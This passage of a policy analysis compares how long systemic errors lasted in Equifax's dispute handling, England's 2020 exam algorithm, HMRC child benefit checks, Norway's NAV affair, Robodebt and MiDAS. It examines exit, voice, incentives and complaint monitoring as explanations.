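Equifax is one of the three big credit reporting companies in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, found that Equifax's handling of disputes had been faulty since at least October 2017. The CFPB issued its *Consent Order* (2025) in January 2025, more than seven years after that date. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

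Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month. A person who disputed an entry online had to choose from a short menu of descriptions, which matched less than a quarter of Equifax's codes. Equifax then sent one or two codes, with any documents the person had supplied, to the bank or debt collector that had reported the entry. The bank or collector replied with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax followed the reply without reviewing it, so the business that might have made the mistake usually decided whether there was one. The CFPB described the process as "almost entirely automated". It also found that Equifax had no way to consider, when handling an individual dispute, whether the bank or collector had a systemic problem.

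People who kept disputing an entry could make it harder to correct. If someone disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. Staff had recognised that Equifax had no procedure for finding people in this situation, but the company did not devote the resources to create one.

In another Equifax error, the company put test code into a live scoring system and sold inaccurate credit scores as a result, according to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, dates this to March 2022 and says it affected hundreds of thousands of people. Equifax said the fault lasted about three weeks, from 17 March to 6 April. This time the lenders who paid for the scores were getting a defective product, and they could buy from two competitors.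 But removing bad code is also much easier than paying to investigate 765,000 disputes a month properly, so the contrast may have little to do with the lenders' ability to leave.

More tellingly, two credit bureaus sided with consumers much less often after the CFPB's new acting director ordered a stop to nearly all the regulator's work in February 2025. Among complaints sent through the regulator, ProPublica found that the share Experian resolved in consumers' favour fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had just come under the consent order, showed no similar decline.

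People could not leave these companies any more easily in 2024 than in 2025, so a lack of exit cannot explain the change. A regulator's threat had apparently put some of the pressure on them that departing customers put on other companies. The companies dispute this and blame a flood of illegitimate complaints from firms that charge people to challenge their credit reports. TransUnion also says it changed how it handles complaints from third parties, and the Equifax order did not specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. Still, it is not obvious why a general increase in bad complaints would spare the one company that had just agreed to federal oversight.

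### Two public monopolies that reversed within weeks

England cancelled its summer 2020 school exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award A-level grades, on which most university places depend. For most classes, the algorithm used the school's past results as a guide to how many pupils should get each grade, then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. An outstanding pupil could therefore get a lower grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed.

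Pupils had no other regulator to turn to. They received their results on 13 August, and on 17 August the government let them have the grades their teachers had given them wherever those were higher. Critics had warned about the method beforehand, so the stopping lag is counted from the first harm and is four days.

An essay from the Hertie School, a German university, argues that protest against such systems works when many people can see the failure and the harm. The exam case fits, but the essay also includes Robodebt, which continued for almost three years after it became a national controversy. One difference is that pupils could prove the error more easily. They could compare the awarded grade with the one a teacher had proposed a few weeks before, while a person with a Robodebt letter might have to find payslips from five years earlier. In the exam case, ministers also had the teachers'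 grades ready as a replacement, and universities were filling their places that week.

The second case began in August 2025, when HMRC, the British tax authority, started using the Home Office's travel records to find families who were receiving child benefit but had left the country. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and entitlement ends after eight weeks abroad. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that in an earlier pilot, 15 investigators took 2,600 people who had left the UK off the benefit and stopped 17 million pounds of wrong payments in less than a year.

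The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* explains that when HMRC expanded the scheme, it stopped comparing the travel records with tax data, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. It also suspended payments before asking any questions. The records included flights that people had booked but never taken. One family missed theirs because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

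HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, and sources disagree about how many were mistaken. In *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, counted over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments HMRC had suspended without warning. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives about 13,700 incorrect suspensions, 9,600 ineligible families and 500 unresolved cases. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee says HMRC had restored payments in more than 70% of the initial cases by January 2026. Part of the gap may exist because officials can restore a payment without confirming that the family is eligible. By any of these counts, at least a third of the suspensions were wrong.

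HMRC began to improve the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It opened no new enquiries after October while it dealt with the problems, brought back the employment checks, and its chief executive apologised, even though the scheme was supposed to save about 350 million pounds over five years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) puts the gross savings from the first rollout at 60 million pounds, compared with the 128 million initially assumed for the year. HMRC corrected the method but kept the policy, and checks under the scheme are due to resume.

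### Norway's benefit errors

Norway had the opposite combination, a long-lasting error that involved little automation. From at least 2012 until 2019, the national benefits agency, NAV, required people on certain benefits to stay in the country, although European social security rules allowed them to travel to other member states. It refused applications and wrongly demanded repayment from at least 2,400 people. Courts wrongly convicted about 80 people of fraud, and some went to prison.

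Academic work often discusses the NAV affair alongside Robodebt and MiDAS, but the cause was a misreading of the law by officials, not a computer program. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges misread it the same way. An appeals tribunal began to rule against NAV in 2017, but the agency kept to its practice for about two more years, a lag similar to the Dutch one. A systemic error can evidently last for years in an agency that people cannot leave even when staff make the decisions themselves, so automation cannot be the only cause of the delays in the other cases.

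| Case | Who bore the loss | Could they leave? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow's home buying | Zillow and its shareholders | Yes, by closing the business | Closed about two weeks after the pause in buying |
| Equifax's dispute handling | People with wrong entries in their files | No | More than 7 years before the order of January 2025 |
| Equifax's wrong scores | Lenders and the people they assessed | Only the lenders | About 3 weeks |
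| Exam grading in England | Pupils | No | 4 days |
| Child benefit checks | Families | No | First improvements 2 to 4 weeks after problems emerged |
| Norwegian benefits | Recipients who went abroad | No | At least 7 years, about 2 of them after the first tribunal rulings |

Among people who could not leave, the errors lasted from four days to more than seven years. Being unable to leave does not by itself cause a long delay, so some other factor must explain the difference.

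### Poverty, visibility and political backing

One possible explanation is the victims' social standing. Many A-level pupils and families who take foreign holidays can draw on articulate parents, professional jobs and a sympathetic press, and neither group arouses much suspicion. The unemployed people accused of fraud through MiDAS had far less standing, as did the Dutch parents, many of whom had low incomes or a migrant background. Being accused of fraud also makes people ashamed to speak and gives others a reason not to listen. But the faults in Equifax's dispute process lasted for years even though credit reporting covers nearly all adults, rich and poor. The postmasters, too, were respectable small business owners before the Post Office accused them of theft.

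How easily victims could see an error better explains how long it lasted. A parent at home in Belfast or Leeds knows that she has not emigrated. The Norwegian recipients would have needed to know European social security law, which their own lawyers had misunderstood, and postmasters could not look inside Horizon. It also matters whether many people discover the problem at once. Pupils all received their grades on the same morning, whereas people with errors in their credit files find out one at a time, usually when a lender turns them down. But visibility explains how long an error lasts before a warning much better than how long it lasts afterwards. Officials in Australia had legal advice about averaging before the scheme began, and the Dutch tax authority had its own adviser's memo for 31 months.

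Political backing might explain that second period, but ministers' initial firmness in defending a system cannot. The education secretary ruled out a U-turn on the exam grades two days before he made one, and the child benefit checks had government support and new staff. The consequences of backing down probably matter more. Better grades cost the Treasury little, and HMRC could restore its old check and keep the scheme. Stopping Robodebt, however, meant abandoning the method on which the whole scheme depended, and exposed the government to claims for everything it had collected.

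These explanations overlap too much for a handful of cases to separate them. Poor people are less able to prove an error, and a government risks fewer votes by defending a system that harms people whom other voters distrust. Being unable to leave could still make each problem worse. An unpopular group that struggles to prove an error has little leverage if it also cannot switch to another provider.

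### The errors that nobody hears about

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that public and private errors become known in different ways. Suppose that public agencies and private firms each make 1,000 systemic errors, and that in both groups 900 end within a month and 100 last for more than a year. Inquiries investigate some of the slow public errors, while a private firm can keep quiet about a slow error that costs it nothing. But a firm that loses half a billion dollars has to tell its shareholders, even if it corrected the error quickly. An observer who relied on published accounts would then find mostly slow errors in government and quick corrections in business, and would conclude that the ability to leave explains the whole difference.

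The exam and child benefit cases show that quick public corrections sometimes become known, but only because those errors affected thousands of people at once. A fair test would need a list of errors from both public agencies and private firms, compiled without regard to how long the errors lasted. It would also need the dates of the first harm, the first warning and the end of each error. The comparison here rests on individual cases.

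Complaint statistics are a poor substitute. The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025, and it attributes much of the resulting strain to people who abuse the process. Money (2026) found that the number published by the Federal Trade Commission, another US regulator, fell by 93% in a year because the two agencies had stopped sharing data.

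### Experiments with patients and hospitals

Research on health services avoids part of this problem because it does not start from scandals. James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, asked 1,528 British adults to imagine that their family doctor's practice had gone from outstanding to much worse, and that an independent inspector had confirmed it. They told a random third that there was no other practice within five miles, another third that there was one, and the rest that there were four. Participants then rated how likely they were to complain, alone or with other patients.

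Hirschman's work supports two predictions about how alternatives affect complaints. Under the "available alternatives" hypothesis, people complain most when they have no alternative, and less as alternatives increase. Under the "effective voice" hypothesis, people with no alternative complain less than people with one, because they expect a monopoly to ignore them. This hypothesis also predicts fewer complaints when there are many alternatives, because leaving is easier.

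James and John found neither pattern. The number of alternatives made no significant difference to whether people would complain or how effective they thought complaining would be, although the groups of about 500 were large enough to reveal a fairly small effect. This counts against the idea that people who cannot leave are too resigned to complain. But the study used only one imagined situation, which involved a family doctor rather than an agency accusing people of fraud. It also did not test whether providers listen to complaints, which is the more important part of the exit hypothesis.

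In the second half of the experiment, James and John told about half the participants that the practice had accepted that its service had declined and was working to improve it. Satisfaction rose by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and among people with an alternative, the intention to leave fell by 1.1 points. Participants had no evidence that the service had improved. This is a little worrying, because a provider may be able to keep its customers and calm its critics, at least for a while, just by acknowledging a problem and saying it is working on it.

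Studies of English hospitals come closer to testing whether providers respond. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose their hospital, which received a fixed price for each patient. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons, Jones and McGuire, 2011) found that deaths after heart attacks then fell faster where hospitals faced more competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found a similar result, with no increase in costs. Critics objected that heart attack patients go wherever the ambulance takes them, so choice could not have saved them. The economists treated these deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall, which is reasonable but indirect.

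An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed on price as well, for contracts with the public bodies that bought care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart attack patients died. Buyers could compare waiting times but not death rates, which were not published. Hospitals seem to have shortened waiting times at the expense of quality that buyers could not see. An unlawful formula inside a benefits system is similarly hard to see, so even a real choice of agency might have done little for people who could not tell that their debts were false.

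### Choosing between algorithms

Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, accept that most people will never understand the systems that make decisions for them. They compare this to hiring a mechanic. The customer cannot check all the work, and if she could, she might as well do it herself. Complex machine learning is even harder to check, because even the engineers cannot follow how the system reached a particular result.

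Dowding and Taylor argue that people need to be able to evaluate an algorithm, which they can do without understanding it, just as airline passengers rely on safety standards and shoppers read reviews. Researchers can test an algorithm from the outside by changing one input at a time and comparing the results. Dowding and Taylor take this method from a study in which American employers received fictional CVs that were identical except for the names. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. If people have several algorithms to choose from and reliable information of this kind, they can avoid the bad ones and learn from each other's experience.

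Dowding and Taylor limit the argument to people who have some say in whether or how they use an algorithm. They set aside harm to everyone else, such as the residents of a district where the police rely on biased crime data. Like those residents, the people who received Robodebt letters had no part in choosing the system.

The method of testing doesn't depend on people being free to choose, so it also works for agencies they cannot leave. An examiner could have entered two invented claimants into Robodebt's program, differing only in when they earned the same annual income, and found that it gave one of them a false debt. But Dowding and Taylor expect much of the money for such tests to come from consumers who want help choosing. People with only one benefits office have no choice to make, so somebody else has to want the results and have access to the program.

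## What an agency gains by carrying on

An agency that has received a credible warning can stop, or it can carry on and hope that the warning is wrong or that nobody acts on it. Carrying on lets it collect the savings it promised without admitting anything, while stopping means refunding what it took and inviting lawsuits and blame. The refund bill grows every month the agency carries on. That is a good reason to stop early, but an agency that has already waited two years has a much larger bill to avoid.

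### Why delay can look cheaper

Suppose a faulty program collects 10 million dollars a month. If the agency stops, it refunds everything and spends 20 million on lawyers and administration. If it continues for another year, either nobody intervenes and it keeps all the money, or somebody forces it to refund everything and pay another 100 million in damages and costs.

Let *A* be the total, in millions, that the agency will have collected by the end of that year, and *p* the chance that somebody forces it to pay everything back. Continuing is worth (1 − *p*)*A* − 100*p* on average, and stopping is worth −20. Continuing is therefore worth more on average whenever *p* is below (*A* + 20) / (*A* + 100).

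- One month after the launch, *A* is 10 + 120 = 130, and the agency gains by continuing unless the chance of exposure is above 65%.
- After two years, *A* is 240 + 120 = 360, and the threshold has risen to 83%.

The agency would gain less by carrying on if its customers could leave. If the error also cost it 15 million dollars a month in lost business, it would do better to stop in the first month, even if nobody would ever find out. After two years, the threshold would be 43% instead of 83%.

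These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that damages stay at 100 million. If damages instead rise with the number of victims, the threshold can fall over time, so heavy damages could partly replace the pressure that departing customers put on other organizations. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the people who pay, which does not appear in the agency's accounts.

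Officials' incentives also differ from their agency's. Taxpayers fund the refunds, but the blame tends to fall on whoever is in charge when the error comes out, so an official who expects to change jobs within a year has a reason to leave the problem to a successor.

### What Robodebt was meant to save

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts, while Social Services handled policy and legislation. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, traces the scheme to a backlog at Human Services. For the 2013–14 financial year alone, tax records suggested that about 260,000 people might have misreported their income. The department had enough staff to review about 30,000 of them.

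Averaging would let Human Services work through the backlog without asking employers for pay records. Its officials planned 866,857 reviews over three years, about ten times what their staff could manage. In December 2014 they calculated that averaging increased the debts by about 13%, which suggests that some of the expected money would come from the error.

Published figures for the savings differ, partly because they cover different things. The largest, in Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, is for a whole package of measures. The final figures come from the Royal Commission. The prime minister read them out on the day of its report, as the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records.

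| Figure | Australian dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in November 2014 | About 1 billion | Savings over four years |
| Draft ministerial brief, January 2015 | 1.2 billion | Gross savings and debts from the planned reviews |
| Budget package | 1.5 billion | Several measures over five years |
| Estimated actual savings | 406 million | The scheme |
| Estimated actual cost | 971 million | Setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme |
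| Net cost | 565 million | Cost minus savings |

The scheme saved about a third of the 1.2 billion dollars that officials had forecast. It cost 971 million dollars, more than twice what it saved. Money magazine lists 112 million dollars in compensation and 30 million for the inquiry alongside that figure. But the Royal Commission included inquiries and settlements in its chapter on costs, so adding these sums could count some of the money twice. The Commission did not try to estimate the wider harm to society in dollars.

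Robodebt was therefore a bad bargain even for the government. While it was running, however, officials did not have the final figures, but they did have a forecast on which a budget measure depended. A lawful version could not have met that forecast. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that without automatic averaging, Human Services would have needed a massive increase in compliance staff and could not have achieved the projected savings.

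### Penalties and fraud business cases

Michigan's agency gained more directly. When an agency recovers a genuine overpayment, it only gets back what it paid out, but a penalty is new money. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS began. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the people accused, takes this from a 2018 article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The figure covers only about half of the 22 months of automatic findings and does not separate false accusations from real fraud. One of her clients, a disabled veteran, had received $8,946 in benefits, and the state charged him another $43,846.

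Kohl writes that the state knew what the program was doing and did not stop it. The growth of the fund does not prove that money was the reason. Michigan's agency had the most obvious financial motive of any in these cases, but it ended the automatic findings much sooner than Australia ended Robodebt. The motive may have mattered more after the automatic findings ended. When Kohl wrote, the agency was still collecting from people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, including some who had never received the decision.

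*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry into fraud policy, found that years of budget cuts had led agencies to rely on "business cases", which compared the expected proceeds of fraud checks with their cost. The inquiry concluded that money from recovered benefits gave agencies an incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none. A business case can work like a target even if no official has a quota, because a team that finds less fraud than forecast may not cover its costs.

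The inquiry also blamed politicians, including members of the parliament that had set it up. Members of parliament and journalists had pushed for tougher action against fraud, and the legislature had left known flaws in the law uncorrected for almost two decades. Australian ministers used similar language. In December 2016 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, warned people with debts on national television: "We will find you, we will track you down". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's later finding that welfare fraud was minuscule.

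Voters who never claim benefits also have a voice, which complicates Hirschman's idea that voice can make up for a lack of exit. In both countries, politicians expected these voters to welcome a tough line. A minister who stopped a fraud programme would have had to explain the decision to them as well as to the people the programme had wronged.

### The 2014 advice and the cabinet submission

In legal advice little more than a sentence long, a lawyer at Social Services wrote on 18 December 2014 that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Six weeks earlier, a policy colleague had written much more bluntly that the method did not accord with the legislation and that he could not see how anyone would defend such debts in a tribunal or court. He added that the department could not let such a debt reach a tribunal at all.

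Social Services meant to drop the idea, but nobody there told Human Services before Christmas. Two Social Services officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. They had not hinted at this to their Human Services colleagues in the October meetings.

By January 2015 a new social services minister, Scott Morrison, had asked for ways to protect the welfare budget, and Human Services proposed averaging as one of them. The brief he received in February acknowledged that averaging would require a change in the law. The government was wary of defeat in the Senate, and senior officials generally understood that a measure needing legislation was less likely to go ahead.

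On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, insisted that officials could not change how they calculated income without new legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the proposal at Human Services, told two of her staff that there would be no averaging. He also deleted the references to averaging from the cabinet submission and added a statement that the method of assessing income would not change. The cabinet's expenditure committee approved the measure on 25 March.

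The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because by then he might have believed that the scheme needed no new law. It also found that the two officials he had misled must have realised by 25 March that the scheme did involve averaging. They had come to believe that this was lawful. Wilson apparently continued to believe for some time that the scheme no longer involved averaging. The deception helped the submission get through, but it does not fully explain why Social Services dropped an objection that its own lawyer had supported.

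### The later warnings

The Royal Commission identified the beginning of 2017 as the point at which the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. Human Services paused the online system that January to make improvements, then resumed. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials had begun 220,439 reviews before 2017, and they carried out about 929,000 under later versions of the scheme. Not every review led to a debt, but about four-fifths of them came after the point at which the government could most easily have stopped. It would then have had far less money to return. (Wilson, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found, also intentionally misled the Ombudsman that year.)

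Another chance came in 2018, when Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice after a tribunal ruled, in a youth allowance case, that the law did not authorise averaging. The firm's draft, delivered in August, cast serious doubt on the scheme. According to *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023), the Royal Commission found that Social Services paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and did not share it with Human Services, which was still raising the debts.

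Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services when Robodebt began, was by then the head of Social Services. She said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019. The Canberra Times reported that lawyers in the department gave evidence that the advice had stayed in their branch for months and that they had feared giving her unwelcome news. An unfinished draft suited everybody in the short term because nobody had to act on it or reject it.

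Human Services briefed the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, in August 2019. The following month, he advised that the government had no proper legal basis for debts that rested solely on averaging. The Royal Commission thought that Human Services should have sought this opinion earlier, and would have had reason to if it had seen the Clayton Utz draft. The announcement that ended such debts came about 15 months after the draft. Fifteen months at Robodebt's average rate of nearly 8,000 victims a month amounts to more than 100,000 people, although the actual rate varied.

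The Royal Commission recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Under that rule, somebody at Social Services would have had to decide what to do with the draft by November 2018, a year before the announcement.

### Split responsibility

The division between the two departments made it easier for each to avoid the question. In October 2014 their heads signed an agreement to work "seamlessly" together. Five days later Withnell reprimanded a colleague at Human Services for sending Social Services an analysis of the backlog, writing that "now we have given away control of it!" Social Services later kept the Clayton Utz draft to itself, and Human Services then kept the Solicitor-General's opinion from Social Services for six weeks.

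Each department could also treat the law as the other's problem. Social Services was responsible for the legislation but did not issue the debts, and Human Services issued the debts but could say that Social Services had agreed to the policy. Bill Shorten, the minister who received the Royal Commission's report, said at a press conference published by the Department of Social Services that Morrison had blamed Social Services, whose leaders blamed Human Services, where officials blamed one another. Shorten was a political opponent of the ministers concerned, but his account fits the documents. The Royal Commission recommended that the two departments disclose legal advice to each other wherever their work overlapped, and that the government review the whole structure.

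Using outside suppliers divides responsibility further. Kohl reports that the company behind MiDAS maintained that the system had worked as the state intended, and that the state asked for it to be turned off only once it had become a big enough issue in the newspapers. On that account, the company was responsible for matching the specification and the state for choosing it. Michigan had also laid off many staff when it automated the work, leaving fewer people who might have noticed that the findings made no sense. Similarly, engineers at Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, knew about faults while the Post Office pursued the debts.

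### Ignorance, fear and dissent

The two managers at Human Services who developed the idea for the scheme, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, believed it was legal, and both the Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that they were sincere. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that officials generally knew the scheme was unlawful and kept it for the money. For decades, compliance officers had averaged a person's income only after searching for better evidence and finding none. Ryman and Britton reasoned that a person who did not answer a letter had also left the department without enough evidence. They overlooked that in the older cases an officer had searched first.

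The National Anti-Corruption Commission described their branch as profoundly ignorant of social security law. It found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the first draft of the submission, although the draft's checklist recorded that somebody had assessed the legal risk. Ignorance and motive are hard to separate here, because people who need a particular answer have less reason to check whether it is right. In July 2014 a lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts suggested that letters should mention only a "possible debt", without an amount. Ryman replied to colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

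Fear also explains some of what happened. Several witnesses said that Withnell's superior, Malisa Golightly, bullied her staff, few of whom dared to bring her bad news. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it most likely that she had told Withnell to do something about Wilson's objection, and that he was too worn down to resist. A separate inquiry into officials' conduct also found that intimidating senior leaders had left employees feeling unable to raise risks, and that colleagues often saw criticism of the scheme as a delay to government policy (The New Daily, 2024).

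Some people spoke up anyway. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker at Human Services, emailed Campbell in February 2017 because she feared that Campbell was being misled. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at the department, questioned the scheme's legality in 2018. The Royal Commission credited Leon, rather than the minister who had claimed credit, with taking the first steps to end the scheme. Taylor lacked Leon's authority to take the question to the Solicitor-General and could only warn someone who had it.

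The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that four of the six people referred to it, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had criticized Morrison for not making sure the cabinet was properly informed, but the Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his officials' advice about the measure, one of 51 in his budget submission. It also quoted the judge in the Robodebt class action, who remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation. Its task was narrower than the Royal Commission's, since it examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and applied a legal definition of corruption that does not cover every serious failure of administration.

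Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that senior officials on fixed-term contracts fear for their jobs and try to please ministers, while ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them. On this view, an unlawful scheme can survive without many dishonest people if those who know about the problem are afraid to mention it and those in charge do not ask. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that officials calculated they would gain by breaking the law. The promised savings mattered mainly because they made questions about the scheme's legality unwelcome.

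### The same incentives in private firms

Like a public agency, a private company that overcharges customers without their noticing gains every month and faces a growing refund bill. Equifax let its faulty dispute process run for years instead of paying for proper investigations. Three private debt collectors earned 11.6 million dollars from Robodebt, according to Money magazine, although the Royal Commission did not find that any of them had acted unlawfully.

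## Complaints: who complains and what the agency can learn

Managers can learn about a faulty program from complaints even when nobody inside the agency is looking for the fault. Glenn (2017), then Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, called complaints about Robodebt "a free and valuable resource" in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. Centrelink is the part of Human Services that pays benefits. But a complaint can get lost at any point between the person harmed and somebody who can change the system.

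### Where complaints disappear

Some people never learn of the decision. In October 2016, while a woman was abroad, Human Services sent debt letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. When she came home, she asked for a reassessment. A debt collection agency still asked her to pay while she waited, and staff then cut the debt from $1,442 to $268.

Others received a letter but no usable reasons. Michigan's unemployment agency had no evidence for its fraud findings, so it could hardly have explained them. In Australia, Human Services asked people to "confirm" their annual income online. A casual security guard confirmed his because the figure was correct. The program then averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777, although he said he had claimed benefit only when he was not working. Staff later reduced the debt to zero.

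People who understood the problem then had to prove it. When the online system launched, the department told people on its website that they needed to keep employment records for only six months, although the reviews went back more than five years. One woman received a demand for 5,875 dollars because the program calculated her debt as if she had worked for the same firm all year. She had left in November 2010, but the firm had since changed owners several times and she could not get payslips from it. The department had confirmed with the firm in December 2010 when she left, but nobody checked its files at first, and a collection agency demanded the money before staff cancelled the debt.

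Shame and fear keep people with grievances from complaining. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, many convicted postmasters faced abuse from local people and became isolated, and some felt forced to move. Fear also made people who disputed shortfalls appear to admit fault. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. The inquiry's chair has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. The payments and guilty pleas would have suggested to anyone reading the files later that Horizon was right.

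People who complain often reach a call handler who cannot change the decision or the program. Dutch parents could complain only through a telephone call centre, whose staff apparently had instructions from 2013 not to help them, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law. An Australian spent more than an hour and a half on three calls about a debt of 92 dollars. The first call handler thought the calculation was wrong and told him to do nothing, but two days later he received a letter demanding payment.

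Even when a complaint succeeds, the agency may not learn what caused the error. Human Services recorded complaints about fewer than 1% of its Robodebt letters. Glenn suggested that staff had settled many cases by reassessing the debt without recording a complaint. The department also treated much more serious cases individually. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the Royal Commission found suicides associated with the scheme may have led to reviews of the particular cases but did not prompt a substantive review of the scheme.

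Hirschman expected complaints to give an organization details that it doesn't get when people simply leave, and complaints about Centrelink did this. Within months of the system's full launch, at least four of the people in Glenn's case studies had worked out that Centrelink had averaged their income, which was the fault in its method. Staff recalculated individual debts but didn't change the method.

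### Who manages to complain

Researchers call the effort and distress of dealing with the state "administrative burden." *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For someone with a Robodebt letter, the learning cost was finding out how the program had calculated the debt and how to challenge it. The compliance cost was tracking down old payslips and waiting on the phone, and the psychological cost was the stress of a debt she did not think she owed.

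These burdens are heavier for some people than for others. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, argue that burdens are both a source and a consequence of inequality. People who are ill, short of money or unused to official forms are more likely to give up, so an agency that waits for complaints will hear less often from some of the people it harms most.

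One woman who complained to the Ombudsman described herself as reasonably well educated and had her payslips, her tax return and a diary of the hours she worked. She still had to ask for several reviews before staff reduced her debt from 2,203 dollars to 332, and she said she did not understand why it had fallen. Another woman emailed a minister to say that she had missed shifts because of the hours she spent on the phone to Centrelink, and had then lost her job. Her email apparently never entered the complaint figures.

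Victoria Legal Aid's *Beyond robodebt* describes a 2019 survey in which 78% of clients reported trouble dealing with Centrelink about their debts. The survey covered only people who had already found a lawyer, so it leaves out anyone who paid because they did not know they could object.

This helps to explain why the British experiment with patients found no link between having an alternative provider and willingness to complain. The experiment measured people's intentions, and a difficult procedure can stop people who intend to complain. A company can create such a procedure as easily as a public agency can, as Equifax did with its short menu of reasons for a dispute.

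### How long a complaint alarm takes

An agency could watch for a rise in complaints. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a week and normally receives 20 complaints, and then a new fault starts to harm 200 people a week. Weekly complaints already vary by chance, so managers have to wait until the increase is too large to be a coincidence.

If an agency normally receives *B* complaints a week and a fault adds *x* more each week, the fault will have added *xn* complaints after *n* weeks. If complaints arrive independently, the normal total over those weeks varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(*Bn*). A common rule is to raise the alarm when the excess reaches three standard deviations, which happens when *n* = 9*B*/*x*².

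| Share of harmed people who complain | Extra complaints a week | Weeks until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | About 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 45 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 180 |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 18,000 |

If 5% of the people harmed complain, a cautious manager who waits a month will see about 120 complaints instead of 80, a rise that is very unlikely to be chance. If 0.05% complain, the alarm takes about 345 years to go off, after the fault has harmed 3.6 million people. A complaint rate 100 times lower makes the wait 10,000 times longer because the wait is inversely proportional to the square of the number of extra complaints per month.

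Sorting complaints by cause shortens the wait for an alarm because it removes most of the unrelated ones. With 20 equally common categories, each normally receives one complaint a week. If all the complaints about the fault fall into one category, then at the lowest complaint rate the alarm takes 900 weeks, or about 17 years, instead of 18,000 weeks. Narrower categories can shorten it much further. Suppose the agency normally receives the complaint "you counted income from a time when I was not working" once every 100 weeks. The fault adds one every ten weeks, so three will arrive within about 30 weeks. Without a fault, the chance of three or more in that time is less than 0.4%.

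An agency with 2,000 such narrow categories would have about seven false alarms every 30 weeks. Each would involve only a few complaints, which an official could read in minutes. Staff can sort complaints this way without knowing the true cause, as long as they record what the person says is wrong.

Services Australia, formerly Human Services, has tried a version of this. Meeting notes on the freedom-of-information website Right to Know describe a draft complaints report with a separate section for "income apportionment", another method of dividing pay between fortnights.

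An alarm of this kind detects changes, so it works badly for a fault that was there from the start. Complaints about Horizon began when the system was introduced, so managers had no earlier fault-free period to compare against. They could easily have taken a steady flow of complaints as normal for a large computer system.

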